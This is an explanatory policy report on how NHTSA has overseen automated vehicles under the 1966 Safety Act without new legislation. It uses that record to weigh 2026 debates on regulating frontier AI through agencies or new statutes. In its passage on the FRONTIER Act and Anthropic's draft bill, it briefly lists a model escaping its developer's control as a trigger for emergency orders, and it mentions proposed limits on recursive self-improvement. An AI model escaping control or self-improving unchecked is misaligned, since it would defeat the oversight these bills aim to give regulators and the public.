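# Overseeing AI through existing agencies when Congress does not legislate: the record of automated vehicles

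## The vehicle bills that stalled and the powers NHTSA already had

Automated vehicles are cars and trucks in which software does some or all of the driving. Google began testing them on California roads in 2009, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Congress has never passed a general law about them. The House of Representatives approved a bill in 2017, but the Senate version never received a floor vote, and no later attempt has succeeded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety agency in the US Department of Transportation, has overseen the vehicles instead. Its powers come from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, or Safety Act, which Congress first passed in 1966.

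AI as a whole is now in a similar position. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal agencies that want to oversee AI systems have to use laws that predate those systems. Automated driving provides close to a decade of evidence on how well that works, how long the results last and who can object to them.

### What the Safety Act provides

Car manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets every federal safety standard in force and attach a label to confirm it, a system known as self-certification. The federal government does not approve cars before they go on sale, but NHTSA buys and tests some models afterwards. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft design before the planes can carry passengers, and European governments also approve types of car in advance.

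The federal standards cover brakes, lights, mirrors, seat belts and dozens of other items. Under the Act, each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be "stated in objective terms", which in practice means a test that any laboratory can repeat. Competence at driving in traffic is much harder to test this way than stopping distance, and NHTSA has no standard for it.

The standards include many requirements written for human drivers, such as where the brake pedal goes and what the mirrors must show. A company that adds cameras and a driving computer to an ordinary car breaks no federal standard, so it can put the car on the road without asking NHTSA. But a driverless pod with no steering wheel or pedals does not meet the standards, however good its software is. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering wheel requirement for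 driverless cars, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

Until the standards change, the pod's maker can apply for a temporary exemption. NHTSA may grant one if, for example, the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one, but on most grounds the Act caps the exemption at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for an automated vehicle, a small van with no room for a person inside. The cap allows a pilot project but is too low for mass production, so carmakers have asked Congress to raise it in almost every bill since 2017.

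Two further powers matter more for software. First, NHTSA can require manufacturers to keep records, file reports and answer questions under oath, with civil penalties for those who refuse. It used this power in 2021 to order companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Second, NHTSA can act against defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which manufacturers must report to owners and the agency and fix free of charge. That duty applies whether or not the vehicle breaks a specific standard, so NHTSA can pursue a fault in driving software even though no standard for such software exists. In a 2016 bulletin, the agency told companies that it regarded automated driving software as motor vehicle equipment and would treat unreasonable risks in it as defects.

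NHTSA can use its defect power only on vehicles already in use, and if a manufacturer refuses to recall them, the agency must be ready to prove the defect in court.

### Levels of automation

Regulators, companies and legislators all describe automated vehicles with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale, defined in document J3016, is based on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination.

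At Level 0 the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the human must supervise constantly and react to whatever the system misses. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system may still request that a human take over, so the human must be ready. A Level 4 system works only in certain places or conditions, but it brings the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis are a familiar example. A Level 5 system would work anywhere a person could drive.

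The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most legally because it separates systems that assist a driver from those that replace the driver. The levels describe how the human and the system share the driving, regardless of how well the system drives. A system that drives for hours without a mistake is still Level 2 if its manufacturer designed it for constant human supervision. The manufacturer therefore has considerable influence over which side of the boundary its product falls on.

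### What the states regulate

The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, leaving drivers to the states. States issue licences, register cars, write traffic laws, require insurance and run the courts where injured people sue. This division was easy to apply when the driver was a person. But a requirement that software stop for a school bus governs both vehicle performance and driver conduct, so either government can plausibly claim authority over it.

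Federal law only partly displaces, or preempts, state law here. Under the Safety Act, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not enforce a different standard for the same aspect. No federal standard covers driving competence, so state rules on the subject have little to conflict with, and states have regulated it in different ways. California requires permits for testing and for driverless service. In October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. NHTSA has issued no comparable permit that it could suspend.

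States have continued to differ in 2026. Texas has a new law regulating automated vehicles. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers it alongside two local incidents. One Waymo car tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane in March, and another drove into floodwater in April. In Washington, D.C., a committee killed a bill to allow driverless taxis on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). States are also writing rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and some litigation, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

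Trucks also fall under a second federal agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates how commercial vehicles operate across state lines, including drivers' hours and inspections. NHTSA sets standards for the truck itself. Different House committees oversee the two agencies, and that split has shaped which bills advance.

### The bills from 2017 to 2026

The first serious attempt at legislation, the SELF DRIVE Act, came close to succeeding. The House passed it by voice vote in September 2017, after the Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it 54–0. The bill would have raised the exemption cap in steps from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles, even where NHTSA had no standard, but left them in charge of licensing, registration, insurance and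 traffic law. Manufacturers would have continued to certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. They would also have had to submit safety assessments and write privacy and cybersecurity plans, but NHTSA could not have made them wait for its review before putting vehicles on the road.

A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Its sponsors, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Gary Peters, hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Several Democrats objected. They thought the exemptions were too generous for unproven technology and feared that the bill would preempt state rules before NHTSA had rules to replace them. Trial lawyers and their allies also objected to arbitration clauses in ride-hailing apps, under which passengers may give up the right to sue in court. They wanted the bill to forbid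 such clauses for people injured by automated vehicles. The bill left the question of who may control and use a vehicle's data to an advisory committee, which satisfied few of the interested parties. In December 2018 the sponsors tried and failed to attach the bill to year-end spending legislation.

Later efforts met much the same objections and made less progress. Committee staff from both parties circulated draft text in 2019 and 2020. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced new versions of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021. Thune tried in 2021 to add larger exemptions to a bill on science and competition with China, but gave up after the Teamsters union and trial lawyers opposed them. Unions had earlier won a concession on trucks, as both 2017 bills left out vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

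Latta's current version, H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require more of manufacturers than the 2017 bill. According to majority staff in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), NHTSA would have to write a rule requiring each manufacturer to maintain a "safety case". This is a documented argument, with evidence, that the manufacturer's automated vehicles are safe. It would have to cover abilities such as responding to emergency vehicles and school buses, obeying local traffic laws and resisting cyberattack. The bill would also create crash reporting requirements, permit vehicles without steering wheels or brake pedals and allow some commercial testing. The subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February.

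H.R. 7390 has gone no further. It was not among the sixteen bills that the full committee sent to the House floor on 21 May, as listed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The committee did approve H.R. 7389, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1. This broad bill renews NHTSA's vehicle safety programmes, with funding of $218 million for fiscal year 2027, and contains very little about automated driving. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the text put before the committee that week, defines automated driving systems by reference to SAE Levels 3 to 5, sets up a working group to educate consumers about them, and includes sections on what sellers must tell buyers of Level 2 cars. Its table of contents lists no framework for automated vehicles and no section on exemptions, although in February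 the staff had advertised "significant reforms" to the general exemption process as part of H.R. 7389. These omissions probably contributed to the near-unanimous vote.

Trucks have done better, a reversal of 2017. On 22 May, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee voted 62–2 for H.R. 8870, the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill to fund roads and transit. Its provisions on automated trucks would be the first federal framework for them, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, though only the committee had voted, despite the title. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks drive at least as safely as human-driven ones. The department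 would also have to formalize the crash reporting that NHTSA's order now requires.

Several clauses seem intended to win labour's acceptance. A human operator must ride in any automated vehicle that carries placarded hazardous materials or mainly children. Remote drivers must hold the proper licences and work from inside the United States, and the hours they spend monitoring a truck count as driving time. Preemption, the most persistent dispute over cars, is barely an issue here, because federal law already overrides some state rules on commercial vehicle safety and the bill only confirms that this extends to automated trucks. The agreement is therefore a limited guide to the prospects for a passenger car bill. Peters and colleagues found that the Energy and Commerce Committee had still not reached bipartisan consensus on H.R. 7390, although the committee's leaders hoped to add it to the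 final transportation package.

That package is late. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported in July that the House would not take up the highway bill before the August recess. The leaders of one Senate committee blamed the number of committees involved, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). Congress then extended the existing highway law to 11 December instead of replacing it (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*).

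The November midterm elections gave Democrats the House. Transportation campaigners, some of whom object that H.R. 8870 would speed untested automated vehicles onto the road, petitioned the party to abandon the bill. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transportation committee, replied that he would not be "starting from scratch" (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*), so the truck provisions have a fair chance of returning. But any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The same applies to narrower proposals, such as Representative Kevin Mullin's July bill on how driverless taxis should behave around emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) linked that bill to Waymo cars that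 had delayed responders.

### Four ways for an agency to act

Without a new statute, NHTSA can still act under its existing one, and its options differ in whom they bind, how much procedure they need and how easily a later administration can reverse them.

| Kind of action | Whom it binds | What comes first | How the agency changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Every company within its terms | A published proposal, public comments and a reasoned response | Normally by a second rulemaking |
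| Order to named companies | The companies on the list | The agency's decision to issue it | By amending or withdrawing the order |
| Guidance | Nobody | Publication, sometimes with comments | By withdrawing or replacing it |
| Case-by-case enforcement | One manufacturer, for one problem | An investigation, and a court case if the manufacturer resists | By closing the case or opening another |

Rules are the strongest of these powers and the slowest to use. In March 2020 NHTSA proposed adapting its crash protection standards to vehicles without manual controls, and it issued the final rule two years later. That change was fairly technical, settling questions such as what counts as a driver's seat when there is no driver. A rule on driving competence would raise harder questions and attract more opposition, and companies or advocacy groups could challenge it in court. Once in force, however,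 a rule also binds companies founded after NHTSA wrote it, and a new administration cannot revoke it just by signing an order.

An order can take effect within days. NHTSA's crash reporting order of June 2021 took effect without prior public comment, and the agency had amended it three times by 2025. Officials who want less reporting can amend an order as quickly as those who want more. An order must also rest on a power the agency already holds over the recipients. The Safety Act lets NHTSA demand information from vehicle and equipment makers, but the agency could not use such an order to require their vehicles to pass a driving test.

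Guidance was the main federal policy on automated vehicles for several years. In 2016 and 2017 the Department of Transportation published documents inviting companies to assess their own systems against a list of safety topics. The 2017 version also invited them to publish the results. Some companies published detailed reports, some published something closer to brochures, and some published nothing, all of which was legal.

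Enforcement starts from a particular fault in a particular vehicle. Unlike guidance, it can compel a remedy, and NHTSA needs to judge only that the behaviour is unreasonably dangerous, without prior agreement on what good driving is. A recall binds only the manufacturer involved, though competitors may read the documents and correct the same fault in their own software.

Until now NHTSA has relied mostly on orders and enforcement, but the current administration has announced that it wants rules as well. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that officials were developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. On 3 September the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy promising "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean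 P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The strategy does not bind manufacturers. To set binding standards, the department has to publish a proposal, take comments on it and find a way to state good driving in objective terms, as the 1966 Act requires.

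## Three views of agencies acting without a new law

NHTSA's promised standard for driving competence would rest on a statute that Congress wrote when every car had a human driver. People disagree about whether an agency should go that far on old authority, and the same disagreement now arises in AI policy. Three positions recur. On the sufficiency view, agencies' existing powers are enough. On the stopgap view, those powers are useful, but only until Congress passes a statute. On the overreach view, an agency acting alone takes power that Congress never gave it. Many people hold more than one of these views.

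### The sufficiency view: existing powers are enough

Old statutes are often broad. The Safety Act's provisions on defects describe a kind of harm and list no technologies, so NHTSA needed no new law to apply them to driving software in 2016, fifty years after Congress wrote them.

In April 2023 four federal officials applied the same reasoning to AI. Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, issued a joint statement with the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division. They said their existing authority covered automated systems just as it covered other practices. Khan added that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. By this reasoning, a lender that discriminates breaks the same law whether it used a clerk or a model to reject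 the applicant. All four had left their posts by early 2025, but the statutes they relied on remain in force.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the general case for this approach by pointing out that NHTSA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can already force dangerous products off the market, whether or not they contain AI. Others describe the approach as regulating the uses of AI rather than the models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that advocates say this spares developers from licences and a mass of technical standards. The paper rejects the approach and proposes regulating the large companies that develop the models.

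Agencies can also learn from real incidents. When NHTSA issued the crash reporting order in 2021, its acting head, Steven Cliff, said the data would help the agency identify safety problems quickly. A legislator drafting a bill in 2017 had to guess how automated cars would fail, but by 2026 regulators had seen them delay emergency crews and drive into floodwater.

The order also has support outside the agency. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports a three-year extension of the data collection and asks for less redaction of crash descriptions, a change NHTSA could make by amending the order. In the group's January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and similar incidents involving their self-driving vehicles.

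The last argument in the case is that rules can come too early. When NHTSA asked for comments on a possible safety framework in 2020, it argued that a standard written before the technology was ready could divert engineers into meeting the wrong test, give the public a false sense of security or even create new risks. The 2017 House bill partly supports this argument. If its bar on state performance rules had become law, Cruise might have had grounds to challenge California's suspension of its permits in 2023.

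Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has a similar fear about AI. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that his "big concern" was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the outcome it was trying to avoid.

The warning against premature rules has lost force for cars since 2017, now that driverless taxis are in service. The Department of Transportation's plan for competency standards still fits the view that existing law is sufficient, because the department would write them under the 1966 Act. AI models change much faster than cars, so regulating them too early is riskier. But a fault in a popular model can reach millions of users before any agency finishes an investigation.

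### The stopgap view: agencies need a statute

Some powers can come only from Congress. NHTSA cannot require approval before a car goes on sale, lift the cap on exemptions, raise its maximum penalties or increase its own budget to hire more engineers. An administrator also cannot stop a successor from withdrawing an order.

Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, made this argument to a House subcommittee in January. Brooks (2026) called the crash reporting order a powerful tool but warned that NHTSA could revoke it at any time. He supported the AV Safety Data Act, a bill that would write the order into law and extend it to incidents short of a crash. He was more critical of the agency's authority over defects, calling it "limited and oftentimes incredibly slow and ineffective". That authority also deals with problems only after they occur.

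The industry wants a statute as well. Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would provide the "regulatory certainty needed to scale deployment nationwide", according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Honda asked for a single national standard to replace differing state rules. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition that campaigns for stricter vehicle law, called the bill "deeply flawed".

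The two camps agree that NHTSA's present powers fall short but want nearly opposite things from Congress. Brooks asked for mandatory minimum performance standards, independent review and a "vision test" for automated vehicles. He wanted federal programmes to cover Level 2 cars, which he said had been involved in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than all the higher levels combined. He also wanted to preserve state powers and lawsuits and to ban compulsory arbitration. The companies mainly want federal law to preempt state law.

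Brooks's sharpest criticism was that the draft bill would displace state law without replacing it with a federal safety standard. The draft required manufacturers only to write a safety case, which he compared to a quiz that they "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". NHTSA could have demanded to see the safety case, but the draft did not require companies to submit it.

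This helps explain why Congress keeps failing to act when nearly everyone asks it to. Each side finds the status quo easier to accept than the law the other side wants. The present arrangement at least leaves states and courts free to act, which matters to safety groups, and it lets companies launch cars that have steering wheels and pedals without federal approval.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

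Britain has enacted the kind of law that the stopgap view calls for. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, after the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had studied the subject for nearly four years.

Under the Act, a vehicle counts as self-driving only after the transport secretary has authorised it. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how each vehicle drives. If the vehicle is designed to have a person who can take over, the Act protects that person from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. A licensed operator must oversee journeys in vehicles designed to run without such a person.

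Regulators will be able to fine companies, order them to fix problems, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn their causes, without assigning blame. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver assistance system in a way that suggests the car can drive itself, which would address part of Brooks's complaint about Level 2.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The Act leaves the details of authorisation and operator licensing to secondary legislation, and the government aims to have the complete system in place in the second half of 2027, more than three years after the Act passed. In June 2025 ministers brought forward one part, permits for small pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services, to spring 2026.

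The UK has settled who may approve a driverless car and who is responsible for it, but it has little evidence yet on whether its new powers correct faults. It also legislated before it had a large driverless taxi industry that could object, and a British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills. The United States already has such an industry, and a majority party in Congress cannot count on passing its bills.

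### The rival AI bills of 2026

In AI policy, the stopgap view took hold quickly after June 2026, when an executive order created a nominally voluntary scheme to give the government early access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat argued that the order laid the groundwork for a mandatory system, in particular through a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous. She thought its failing was that it left participation optional.

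By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most detailed bipartisan effort began in June with a 269-page House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have given a statutory basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body (Axios, 2026, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*). Large developers would have had to write risk management plans before releasing new models and report serious incidents. In exchange, Congress would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would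 do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

OpenAI suggested a similar bargain, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would copy recent state laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI.

In July the House sponsors, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. On 16 October Politico published a competing text, a confidential draft that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been showing to lawmakers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a much more drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

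| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | Private verifiers whom the Commerce Department licenses | Private evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | A new cabinet-level agency |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, by temporary order | A federal court, at Commerce's request | The new agency, on top of a statutory ban |
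| Who can tighten the standards later | A new under secretary, by rulemaking | Only Congress | The new agency |
| State law | Preempts state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | Preempts state frontier AI laws and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No preemption in the sponsors' summary |

The FRONTIER Act would scale its duties to the size of the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo annual audits. The heaviest duty, continuous assessment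 by a licensed verifier, would apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The verifier would check whether the company had reduced risk far enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would depend heavily on the verifier's judgement, whereas the Safety Act requires "objective terms".

Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same threshold for stopping a model as the FRONTIER Act. Both require an imminent risk of around 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days or a final one lasting 90. The developer could then contest the order in court, where the Secretary would bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would instead require Commerce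 to persuade a federal court first, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would be required to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it in use. NHTSA already works under a similar arrangement when a manufacturer refuses a recall. But a defective car usually injures a few people at a time while the case proceeds, whereas the bills address events that could injure dozens at once.

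The draft also fixes its terms, as the sufficiency view warns. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes Anthropic defending the draft as "sensible policies", but within days the company promised to revise the text. In November its chief executive called for more ambitious legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would put evaluators inside the companies and impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

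Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar want to stop the most advanced AI systems altogether. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that definition might cover models already on sale. The bill would pause advanced development until a new agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

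None of these proposals is close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus in Congress in September and a president still opposed to regulation. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, saw more willingness to regulate than before but no quick route to a law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the SELF DRIVE Act has also stalled. Like the vehicle bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

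### The overreach view: agencies take power Congress did not give them

An agency can change a company's behaviour without making a rule or proving anything. In October 2016 NHTSA wrote to Comma.ai, a small start-up that planned to sell a $999 kit for steering ordinary cars and controlling their speed on highways. NHTSA had not found a defect, but it demanded information about the kit's safety and threatened penalties of up to $21,000 a day if the company did not answer. George Hotz, the founder, cancelled the product the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers.

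That year's federal guidance raised a similar worry. Carmakers feared that its voluntary safety assessment would become compulsory without rulemaking, and California did propose to require it. In the 2017 version, the federal government urged states not to turn the guidance into law.

These cases are mild because Congress had expressly given NHTSA the power to demand information and the guidance was public. J. Benton Heath, a law professor at Temple University, made a more serious charge about AI in Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published days after the June order. The order invoked no statute that would let the government license models, and Heath argued that courts would quickly have blocked a licensing scheme without one. He therefore asked why companies would volunteer.

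Heath answered that the order offers them privileged access. Officials decide by a classified process which models the scheme covers, then work with developers to choose "trusted partners" who receive those models early. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access lasts. Officials and leading companies could use that discretion to keep competitors out, and everyone else would have reason to seek their favour. Heath noted that the law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients to position themselves for selection. Under the order, government agencies were to design the details with AI developers, and it named no other participants.

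Soon afterward, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request. These events support Heath's point about discretion, but they fit less well with his suggestion that the largest companies would find the arrangement comfortable. Anthropic was the target of the export controls, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit on his company's model "bad news".

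When the president signed the order, Dean Ball argued that it would work as compulsory licensing. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written at the end of June, he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot show that officials treated it worse than a rival, and officials can ask for things that no statute would let them require.

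Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, gives two examples of where this could lead. An administration could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. It could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner did not allege that either had happened, and he accepted that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

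That concession points to the main difficulty with the overreach view, which is that if a model does pose an urgent danger, waiting for Congress could be worse than acting on doubtful authority. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this choice by giving the Commerce Secretary an emergency power with expiry dates, judicial review and reports to Congress. It would also make that power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A determined administration could presumably still act by citing another ground.

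### People who combine the views

Conner combines the stopgap and overreach views. He wants Congress to grant a limited power to restrict models because he thinks the executive branch is already using an unlimited one. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, shares some of his suspicion but wants a smaller role for government. In the institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, he praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing but was uneasy about officials selecting trusted partners.

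Ball has drawn on all three views. He opposed California's first major AI safety bill in 2024, supported its narrower successor in 2025 after new models had impressed him, and proposed with Ramakrishnan that statutes should cover the largest developers. By June 2026 he was criticising the administration for licensing without rules. These positions are compatible, because a person can think that a bad statute would do lasting damage and that officials with no statute to follow are worse.

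The White House combines the views in its own way. An executive order of December 2025 called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, while the executive branch, by LawAI's account, began the work before Congress acted. Anthropic's draft bill can also be read as a combination of views. The company wants a statute, but after the export controls it seems to want protection from the agency that would enforce it.

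### Four questions on which the views part

The three views lead to different predictions about whether the tools correct faults, whether they reach AI, whether they last, and who authorised them.

If existing powers are enough, NHTSA's investigations should find dangerous behaviour in driving software, recalls should fix it within months, and the same fault should seldom return. If Brooks's criticisms are right, the record should show action following injuries, cases running for years and some remedies failing. Supporters of the overreach view can accept either outcome, but they predict that officials with wide discretion will put more pressure on companies they dislike than on those with the most dangerous products.

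Unlike cars, general-purpose AI models are not physical products and have no dedicated regulator. On the sufficiency view, this will matter little, because most harm occurs when someone uses a model for lending, hiring, medicine or another activity that an agency already oversees. On the stopgap view, there will be a large gap where the model itself is dangerous before anyone has put it to a regulated use, as with a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. On the overreach view, officials will fill that gap with laws meant for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

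Supporters of the sufficiency view expect the tools built on the Safety Act to last, because the Act has stayed in force through every administration since 1966. They predict that new officials will amend those tools but keep their core. Supporters of the stopgap view expect anything less than a rule to be at risk whenever a new president takes office. If Heath is right, the formal policy could change easily while the advantages it gave to favoured companies persisted.

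The three views differ most on whether agencies have the authority to act. On the sufficiency view, Congress has already authorised NHTSA's work on automated vehicles, in deliberately general language, and courts should uphold it. Supporters of the stopgap view agree about crash reports and recalls, but think only elected legislators should decide whether to require approval before release or override state law. They predict that agencies will either avoid those steps or lose in court when they take them. Supporters of the overreach view say that nobody authorised the June scheme for AI models. They expect judges to reject such a scheme if a case reaches them, but recognise that one might not, because a company that needs officials' permission to release its next model has good reason not to sue.

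## How the crash reporting order works and what it reveals

Since 2021, the crash reporting order has been one of the main ways NHTSA learns of faults in driving software, which it must do before it can act on them.

### Where the order gets its force

The order rests on a provision of the Safety Act, 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), which lets NHTSA require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". NHTSA can do this "by general or special order", without writing a rule. Because NHTSA classes driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", a company that has never built a car can count as a manufacturer. The recipients of NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version in force since 16 June 2025, include Ford, Honda, the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm, and comma.ai, the start-up that cancelled its driving kit in 2016.

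The order's legal purpose is to help NHTSA check whether companies are meeting their existing duties on safety defects.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to approve this kind of data collection, and companies may ignore a request that lacks OMB's approval. OMB last approved the order in March 2023, for three years, and NHTSA applied for three more years in spring 2026. The order itself runs until April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

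### Why earlier rules missed these crashes

Carmakers already had to report some deaths and injuries under NHTSA's early warning rules, which grew out of the Firestone tyre failures of 2000. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, prepared for OMB, explains why those rules were of little use for automated driving. Manufacturers had to report a death only if someone outside the company had alleged a defect. Small manufacturers did not have to report injuries, and companies that operated automated vehicles without making them reported nothing. The reports arrived quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had an ADS or Level 2 system.

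If a small start-up's test car had hit a cyclist and broken her arm in 2020, the start-up would have had no duty to report the injury. NHTSA would have learned of it from the news or a complaint, if at all. A large carmaker might have reported a similar crash, but months later, after evidence from the scene was gone, and without mentioning that software was driving.

The order still has no adequate substitute. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, told NHTSA in 2026 that the order was the only mandatory reporting system of its kind in operation.

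### What companies must report, and when

The order requires reports only from companies that NHTSA has named and served with it, not from drivers, owners or independent dealers. It covers crashes on public roads in the United States in which an ADS or Level 2 system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Without that window, the data would omit crashes in which the system handed control back two seconds before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

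The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking makes two other cars collide.

The deadline runs from when a company has "notice" of the crash, which may be well after the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include information from any source and in any form, such as data from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company is not allowed to wait until it has verified the facts.

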